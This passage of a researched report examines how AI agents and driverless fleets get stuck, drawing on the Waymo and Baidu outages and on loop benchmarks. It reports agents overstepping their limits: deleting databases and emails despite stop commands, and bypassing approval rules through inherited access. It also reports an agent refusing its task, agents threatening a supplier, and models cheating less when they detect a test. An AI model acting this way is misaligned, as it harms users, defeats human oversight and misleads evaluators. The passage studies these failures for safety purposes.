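Most failures in the second row involved agents acting on their own, which is plausible because they can finish an action before anyone reacts. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. But the table does not show how common these failures are, because the collection contains only publicly reported incidents. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

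Two of the failed interventions resemble Hochstein's scenario. In one, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In the other, an agent began deleting a user's email and kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. She had to end the program at her computer, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

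Wang and colleagues found that people often regained control only by bypassing the agent, for example by using a second device or asking an administrator. The model has to interpret a stop command sent in the conversation, whereas ending the program works whatever the model does. They also found few controls between letting an agent continue and shutting it down. Useful intermediate controls might suspend one permission or pause the agent while keeping its record of the task.

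Asking a person to approve each important action does not always help. An agent may skip the approval step, or the person may start approving everything without checking. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve production changes. It deleted and recreated part of an AWS service, and the service was unavailable in mainland China for about 13 hours.

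Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, used simulated robots to test control software that runs outside the agent. The software checked each proposed action, monitored it while it ran, and could stop it, undo it or let a person take over. It blocked about 96 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the share of unsafe actions that continued fell from 100 percent to 22 percent, so the software still missed many problems. The researchers have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

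### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these controls in high-risk AI systems. Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to detect anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Providers must also make them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

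The Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button would therefore not be enough if those people did not know when to press it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this, but does not require one in every system.

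In 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the start of these requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The oversight rules do not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, which have separate EU legislation. An AI agent that responds to outages is covered only if its use counts as high-risk. It could be if the agent serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or a public heating supply. An agent that investigates failed tests at a software company would normally fall outside the rules.

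## What happens when many systems ask for help at once?

Escalation works only if somebody is free to answer. A company that runs hundreds of driverless cars normally needs few helpers, because the cars get into difficulty at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average 16 cars need help at once, and 30 helpers are enough all but about 1 time in 2,000. But if a power cut puts one car in ten in difficulty at the same moment, those 30 helpers have 80 cars to deal with. This is a *shared failure*, in which one cause affects many systems together because they run the same software, drive in the same city and rely on the same helpers.

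### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

The cars could already handle dark signals by treating the intersection as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. But in some cases, a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

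Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services in the state:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals are dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number and answers slow down. Some cars stand still at dark intersections. |
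| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out. |

The cars coped for the first five hours, but as they met more dark signals towards evening, more of them asked for confirmation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the requests surged, which supports his view.

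People phoning Waymo also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, contrasted this with the 30 seconds the law requires. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, so the problem delayed the people trying to report it. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately, but a dispatcher can't normally do that.

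At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

### What the figures count

City officials and journalists have used several numbers to describe the evening, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
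| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day |
| 829 | Cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help |
| At least 63 | Times that somebody had to retrieve a car |
| 31 | Calls from the emergency department to the hotline |

The 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops, an average of almost two per car. SFCTA mistakes these stops for cars when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest ended in retrievals, including those of some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved, but the head of the emergency department told the supervisors that city crews had moved many.

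Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 also doesn't give a failure rate, because, as Waymo points out, some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle in front. On the other hand, a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once, and Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that the company at first withheld even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later.

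### How a short surge becomes a long queue

Waymo has not said how many requests arrived each minute, but invented numbers can show how the delay builds up. Suppose 30 helpers each clear one request a minute, and a blackout brings 45 requests a minute for 20 minutes. The helpers clear 600 of the 900 requests, which leaves 300 waiting. A car that asks at that moment waits

300 / 30 = 10 minutes.

After only four minutes, the queue reaches 60 requests and the wait reaches two minutes. If requests fall to 20 a minute when the surge ends, the helpers shorten the queue by 10 requests a minute and need another half hour to clear it. In all, about 1,200 requests wait more than two minutes.

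This calculation leaves out how waiting cars harm one another. A car standing in a lane may block a second car, which then asks for help too. Suppose every 20 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute. Then 300 waiting cars add 15 requests a minute to the ordinary 20. The helpers cannot clear 35 requests a minute, so the queue keeps growing after the surge has ended. The blocked cars are then a sustaining effect, like the retries in an overloaded server.

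In this example the tipping point is 200 waiting cars, because they generate 10 extra requests a minute, which equals the helpers' spare capacity. Blocked cars also add requests during the surge, so the queue reaches 200 cars after about ten minutes. The queue from a nine-minute surge would clear by itself, but after a twelve-minute surge it would keep growing until most of the fleet stood still or the company took cars off the road.

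Something like this may have happened in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause spiralling delays, worse than the shortage of helpers alone would explain. Waymo lists waiting behind a stationary vehicle among the causes, but doesn't say how many times it happened. Cars clearly blocked one another, but it isn't clear whether this produced enough requests to keep the queue growing.

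### The Baidu outage in Wuhan

Help came slowly in San Francisco, but in the Chinese city of Wuhan, the cars may have lost contact with their helpers altogether. On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

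Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. The police reported no injuries, although other vehicles rear-ended some of the cars. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on an elevated ring road, and his 20-minute journey took almost two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only when the emergency call system responded, which suggests that it could still drive but lacked an instruction. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the system repeatedly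 cut off a passenger's emergency calls and that the passenger phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

The police attributed the outage to a "system failure" but gave no details. Because so many cars stopped together, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system is more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the communication breakdown as fact and adds that the cars were programmed to stop where they were if they lost the connection, but it names no source. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not published the cause or what it had repaired. A lost connection is therefore the most likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it publicly.

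Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April, regulators stopped issuing new licences across the industry for cars that drive without human intervention and told local governments to carry out safety reviews, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and that some cities then resumed issuing licences. By August, people could again call an Apollo Go car in three of Wuhan's outlying districts. No cause has been published, so outsiders can't judge whether the outage could recur.

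### When is a stop safe?

A driverless car that cannot or should not continue its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard defining the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system sends a request, while a level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition without a person's help.

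Smith has argued for years that the term's definition should set a minimum standard of safety that a stop has to meet. Without one, "minimal" could mean only the least risky option available to the car. A car that can only brake would then meet the requirement by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway. With a minimum standard, that stop would count as a failure, and designers would have to give the car some way of reaching the roadside.

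The floor also affects what a company may call its product. Smith thinks a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it simply pauses in a live lane when a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3. He regrets that "minimal risk condition" may give way to "mitigated risk condition", the phrase in the new UN rules. The new term is even weaker, since a mitigated risk can still be large.

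There is a good case for stopping, however. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defends the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety strategy. If a car has lost contact or detected a fault it can't identify, driving on could be worse than blocking a lane. At an intersection where the signals are out, a wrong decision can kill someone, while waiting for confirmation usually does little harm. Waymo also argues that the disabled signals were the main cause of the gridlock in San Francisco, where the city had advised residents to stay home.

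How long a car should wait depends on the traffic around it. Suppose that crossing without confirmation adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that costs $1 million, or $10 on average. If the waiting car delays other people at a cost of $1 a minute, it should wait up to ten minutes for an answer. If it blocks a busy street at a cost of $10 a minute, the limit is one minute, and if an ambulance is behind it, perhaps a few seconds. Waiting was a sensible rule for one car in a small outage but became a bad one when hundreds of cars followed it in the same streets.

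### Comparing the remedies

The invented surge of 45 requests a minute gives a rough comparison of what an operator could do. The table leaves out the extra requests from blocked cars.

| Remedy | Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for a car that asks then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10 minutes |
| 20 more helpers | Very few | Very short |
| Urgent requests first, if one in ten is urgent | 300 | Very short if urgent, about 12 minutes if not |
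| One decision that settles 40 of every 45 requests | Very few | Very short |
| Cars park if nobody answers within 2 minutes | 90, and another 210 have parked | At most 2 minutes |

Extra staff are the simplest remedy, but they have little to do on ordinary days. Reserve staff who can start quickly cost less. If 30 of them join after ten minutes, when 150 requests are waiting, the queue clears ten minutes later. Mahmood wants Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies. Missy Cummings of George Mason University says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance.

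Shanghai already has such rules for test and demonstration vehicles. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, they require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval. At one officer for every three cars, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have needed 277 officers, about four times Waymo's 70 assistants, although the two jobs are not the same. The rules also require the operator to send someone to an immobilised car within 15 minutes.

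Ranking requests by urgency can get an ambulance through, though it does not shorten the queue. It also helps to start with the cars that block others, because each may be causing new requests. Smith points out that gridlock may clear only if cars move in a particular order. That order is difficult to arrange with software that treats every car as a separate case.

A single decision for the whole fleet avoids repeated work. The helpers in San Francisco kept answering much the same question, and one person who knew about the blackout could have answered it for every car. But a mistake in that answer would also have reached every car. On December 20, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a general instruction to treat dark signals as four-way stops would have been wrong there. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the instruction to one district and a few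 hours, and by letting a car ask for help if it detects something unusual.

A safe default is the only remedy in the table that still works when the connection fails, because the others all need a message to reach the car. This matters in a disaster because networks can fail too. The San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake. But the car needs somewhere to park. A car in a traffic jam can't reach the kerb, and 210 cars may not find 210 spaces, so each car has to stop waiting for help before traffic blocks it in.

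Chinese regulators are moving towards such a default. Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes a draft rule under which a level 3 car moves to where it does not hinder traffic and then stops if the driver fails to take over. In July 2026, China issued its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the standard defines when and how a car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. The version submitted for approval in June required a car to handle the situation with its own onboard system if communication became unstable or remote help failed.

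### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should help the company react faster than it did in December, when it took almost an hour. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there make fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors in March that with this message the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. The company has also set up a system for prioritizing operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. It would not say when it would have more capacity to answer requests, and it told the state regulator that the event called for no new rules.

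There is little evidence so far of how well the changes work. Waymo's cars have caused jams in San Francisco at least twice since then, but not because of dark signals. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

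Neither event tests the blackout message, which could work perfectly and still not help in a flood. But both suggest that the fleet remains vulnerable to other triggers. Another large blackout would test the message properly if Waymo published how many requests its cars made per dark signal crossed and how long the slowest answer took.

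## How often do AI agents get stuck, and how often do they get out?

Stuck AI agents are harder to count than stalled driverless cars because they usually keep acting. So researchers often look for repetition, using rules like those of the loop detectors described earlier, and then check whether the agent still finishes the task.

This gives two separate rates. The *looping rate*, L, is the share of tasks in which the agent starts to repeat itself. The *recovery rate*, R, is the share of those tasks that it still completes. If N is the success rate in tasks without a loop, the overall success rate is

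(1 − L) × N + L × R.

Agents with the same overall success rate can differ greatly in how often they loop and how often they recover. Suppose two agents complete every task in which they do not loop. One loops in 20 percent of its tasks and never recovers. The other loops in 80 percent, but recovers and completes the task in three quarters of those. Both succeed 80 percent of the time, but a monitor that stopped every looping agent would leave the first agent's success rate unchanged and reduce the second's to 20 percent.

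### Races through Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, February 2026) measured how often AI agents get stuck and how often they get out, using a game in which a model travels from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. At each step, the model receives the titles of the current page and the target, a list of the pages it has visited, and up to 50 links. It chooses one link and has 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route takes three or four steps in the 200 easy games, five or six in the 150 medium games, and seven or eight in the 100 hard games.

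A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. A recovery is a game with a loop that the model still solves within 30 steps.

| Difficulty | Model | Games with a loop | Looped games solved | All games solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% | 95% |
| Medium | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% | 45% |
| Medium | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% | 39% |
| Hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% | 23% |
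| Hard | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% | 18% |

On easy games, Gemini 3 Pro rarely looped and usually got out. It looped in 13 percent of them and failed to solve 38 percent of those, which account for nearly all of its failures. The two models on medium games looped equally often, but Kimi K2 recovered in nearly twice as large a share of the games where it looped.

Both rates were worse on hard games. Nearly all models looped in more than 80 percent of them, and most almost never recovered. The 10 and 12 percent in the table are the highest recovery rates of any model. Many agents also stayed in the same place for a long time. In an average hard game, GPT-5 Nano visited its most frequent page about seven times.

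Ziomek and colleagues give two recovery rates for Claude Opus 4.5 on hard games, 1 percent in the main text and 12 percent in an appendix. The 12 percent figure must be about right, because with a recovery rate of 1 percent the model could have solved at most 9 percent of all hard games, and it solved 18 percent.

The formula also helps to compare remedies. If Gemini 3 Pro recovered twice as often on hard games, its success rate would rise from 23 to about 31 percent. If it looped half as often, the rate would rise to about 61 percent. The second figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the model would solve the newly loop-free games as reliably as those it originally finished without a loop, which were probably easier.

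Gemini 3 recovered from a loop in one game but not in another. In the first, it went from the page "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15. At step 26, it noted the loop, chose "Ephesus" instead and reached the target in time. In the second, it spent most of steps 8 to 30 moving between two neighbouring places in India, Bawal and Rewari, and never reached the target.

The definitions are simple enough to apply to thousands of games, but they have weaknesses. A single return to an earlier page counts as a loop, even if the model is sensibly backing out of a dead end. A model that breaks out of a loop at step 26 and needs six more steps counts as not recovered. Longer routes also give the model more chances to repeat a page and fewer spare steps afterward, so some of the decline on hard games would occur even if the model were equally good at changing its plan.

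Better individual choices may not be enough to fix the problem. Ziomek and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pick the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5 to 67.5 percent on easy games but stayed at zero on hard ones. They call the experiment preliminary, and the training covered only single steps.

### Loops as a share of all actions

*TIDE* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a loop. An agent that leaves a situation and returns to it has completed a cycle, which may have been useful exploration. Only an immediate repetition of the same cycle counts as a loop. The *loop ratio* is the share of the agent's actions that belong to such repetitions. For example, if an agent goes from A to B and back twice in a row, the second trip is a loop and the ratio is 50 percent. An action that changes nothing is also a cycle, so repeating it immediately counts toward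 the ratio.

The study covers five environments: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), AlfWorld (household chores described in text), Sudoku, and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table shows the loop ratios of six of the 17 models.

| Environment | Qwen3 4B Instruct | Qwen3 30B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
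| BlocksWorld | 15.8% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FrozenLake | 32.0% | 37.7% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Sudoku | 22.5% | 4.2% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AlfWorld | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WebShop | 36.7% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family loop less. This holds in most environments, but in FrozenLake the larger Qwen and Llama models looped more than the smaller ones. The two Llama models differ in version as well as size. gpt-oss-120b, a large model from OpenAI, still spent more than 9 percent of its actions on loops in both AlfWorld and WebShop.

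Llama 3.3 70B revisited at least one page in 73 percent of medium Wikipedia games, but its loop ratio here, the share of actions that repeat a whole cycle, never reached 10 percent. These figures are compatible because they measure different kinds of repetition in different tasks.

An agent with a low loop ratio can still fail most of its tasks. In FrozenLake, Llama 3.1 8B spent 5.4 percent of its actions on loops and completed 12 percent of the tasks, while Qwen3 30B spent 37.7 percent on loops and completed 61 percent. An agent can fail in a different way each time, or waste many moves and still finish. The loop ratio also does not measure how often agents recover, because it does not record what happened after each loop.

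*Probing an Embodied LLM* tested GPT-4o on a simulated version of the paper's mechanical puzzle, sometimes reporting the opposite of what the model's last action had done. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23 percent of the puzzles. When 40 percent of the reports were false, it solved about 66 percent and repeated sequences of moves less often. Wrong information should make a puzzle harder, so the false reports most plausibly helped by breaking up the repetition. Each condition had only 30 attempts, and GPT-4o is an old model.

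### The vending machine that derailed

Games of 30 steps show little about how an agent behaves over months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) tested this by having models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, instruct an assistant program to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

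Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, finishing with cash and goods worth $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But every model had runs that derailed, usually in the same way:

1. The supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told the assistant to stock the machine.
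3. The assistant reported an error, because the goods would not arrive until later that day.
4. The agent treated the error as a serious failure and pursued a solution to a problem that did not exist.

The trigger was gone within hours, and the agent could have discovered this by checking the stock again. But the mistaken conclusion stayed in its record and led to further mistakes. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime, and refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini kept writing that it would move to the next day but did not call the tool to do so. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

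A few runs recovered, but Backlund and Petersson write that this was rare and do not give a rate. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and sold some goods.

Final wealth is a poor sign of whether an agent got stuck, because an agent that gives up early loses little except the daily fee. Claude's run with the FBI report ended with $476 and no sales, while GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run and finished with $335.

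### Why a full context window did not explain it

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In this test, each agent received only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word), although it could save notes. Agents might therefore have failed because the window filled up and older information dropped out.

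Backlund and Petersson checked this by comparing the day on which the window filled with the day on which sales stopped for good. These are averages for six of the nine models they compared:

| Model | Window full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | Day 52 | Day 86 |
| GPT-4o | Day 50 | Day 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
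| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Two models stopped selling long before their context windows were full, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. The correlation between the date a model's window filled and the date it stopped selling was only 0.167. With nine models, a correlation that low doesn't rule out a moderate relationship, so the individual cases are better evidence.

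The result rules out a full context window as the only cause, but a long record could still do harm. In another test, agents using GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one. *TIDE* also reports that several models did better in FrozenLake without access to their earlier moves. A longer record can preserve the mistake that started the trouble as well as useful facts.

### What newer models do

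Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version of the test, lasts a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It is harder because suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds.

The best models no longer seem to break down. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no decline in performance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, at $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

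Better models are probably the main reason for the improvement, but the new version also has clearer scoring rules, better note-taking tools, and reminders. These changes could help an agent avoid the kind of confusion about deliveries that derailed earlier agents. The published scores don't show how many runs got stuck or recovered.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. Weak bargaining and cautious investment probably explain more of the gap than getting stuck in loops does.

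Claude Fable 5.2 had a disappointing result without breaking down. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news post from November, reports that the model came twelfth in a simulated year of running a vending machine. It recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper about how the simulation calculates sales. It then treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It kept trading, so neither a loop detector nor a count of abandoned runs would have flagged it.

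### When users keep rejecting the answer

Agents can also get stuck in a conversation, where the repetition comes partly from the user. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) asked nine models questions and rejected every answer, in conversations of three to eight turns. Some questions were number puzzles with no solution, and others asked for facts or opinions. The rejections ranged from a neutral "No, that's not right" to insults. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored each response for expressed frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counted as high.

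Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model from Google, gave high-frustration responses 35 percent of the time on average, and over 70 percent of the time in the eight-turn conversations. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the rate was below 1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into long self-criticism but stayed coherent, while some of Gemma's responses broke down into capital letters and rows of repeated symbols.

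Gemma's average frustration score rose gradually over the eight-turn conversations, from 1.5 at the first turn to 5.5 at the last. A short test with one or two rejections would have missed most of the problem.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses, each a calm and a frustrated answer to the same question. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. The share of high-frustration responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, including on kinds of question not in the training. The model's scores in mathematics and science did not fall. Training on calm examples alone did not work.

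The training stopped Gemma from getting into this condition but did not teach it to get out. To test recovery, the researchers had the trained model continue responses that were already extremely frustrated. It still scored 5 or more in 38 percent of cases. This was better than the original Gemma, but no model tested recovered consistently. The drop to 0.3 percent therefore shows that the model gets stuck less often, but it is little evidence of what happens if something else pushes the model into the same state.

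*Model Drama*, a newsletter post written with help from several AI models, objects that the scoring confused distress with firm disagreement, and cites three responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a 4 for refusing to invent an explanation of the "De Monsa rule", which it did not recognize. GPT-5.2 received a 5 for pointing out that the numbers in a question were inconsistent. Grok 4.1 received a 6 for telling the user that the two of them were at an impasse. All three are reasonable answers to a user who keeps rejecting correct statements.

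The objection is fair for these examples, but it cannot explain the difference between the families. Fewer than 1 percent of the other families' responses scored 5 or more, so removing the misjudged ones would slightly widen the gap. The error could have more effect on the exact rate for Gemma, but the Gemma responses quoted in the paper are mostly apologies or breakdowns, not arguments with the user. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, scored within one point of the first on 78 percent of a sample, although both judges could have misunderstood the responses in the same way.

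Soligo and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the post. In their paper, they had already accepted that some negative expression may be appropriate when a user is hostile, and that the ideal rate is not necessarily zero. They also described their tests as narrow. Few real users reject every answer seven times in a row, so 35 percent is not an estimate of how often Gemma behaves like this in ordinary use.

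### Tests and deployed agents

Newer models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures from an automated audit. Investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic does not report how this changed the model's behaviour.

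A small experiment gives some idea of how much recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task with an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when it was told at the start of the instructions that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they cover only cheating on one task, so they don't show whether a model also loops less when it recognises a test. On the vending machine task, recognising the test seems to have made Fable 5.2 perform worse, so the error in benchmark results could go in either direction.

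The tests also leave out conditions that affect deployed agents. In the Wikipedia game, a wrong click wastes one step and harms nobody, and the agent cannot ask for help. A deployed agent may have a loop detector or a user who interrupts it, which would raise the recovery rate. But it may also do something it cannot undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and then leaving the loop is not a full recovery.

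Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, comes closer to real conditions. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. That is weak evidence that the agents were stuck, because most new businesses would lose money in their first three days.

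The ranking has the same flaw as final wealth in the original vending machine test. An agent that stopped working on the first morning would have beaten all three models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, but it sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude's five businesses made 11 sales in total and lost about $200 each.

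## Why is knowing that one is failing not enough to stop?

Announcing a decision to stop doesn't end an AI agent's task, because the agent also has to issue the command that ends it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, an agent wrote "I am giving up" around turn 71, then repeated the same reasoning on the next turn instead of stopping.

Getting out of a failing condition takes at least four steps, and an agent can fail at any of them:

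| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Noticing that something is wrong | The agent keeps trying a route after something has blocked it. |
| Judging what it means and how serious it is | The agent sees the error, but mistakes a legal restriction for a technical fault. |
| Choosing a different action | The agent writes plans without settling on a next step. |
| Carrying the action out | The agent does something that contradicts its own plan. |

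The examples of noticing and judging come from *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests agents in environments that change during the task. The other two are failure types defined in *Sentry* (2026).

Improving one step helps little if another is much weaker. Suppose an agent notices 95 percent of its failures, judges 90 percent of those correctly, chooses a new action in half of the remaining cases, and carries out 90 percent of its choices. It escapes 38 percent of its failures (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.90). Noticing every failure would raise this to only about 40 percent, while choosing a new action 90 percent of the time would raise it to 69 percent.

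Thinking "I may be in a failed state" is only the first step, because it leaves open how serious the problem is, what to do and when. A rule such as "if the same test fails three times, stop and report it" settles these questions in advance. People face the same difficulty. The crew of Air France 447 identified the fault within 11 seconds but never called for the procedure that dealt with it.

### Pilots short of oxygen

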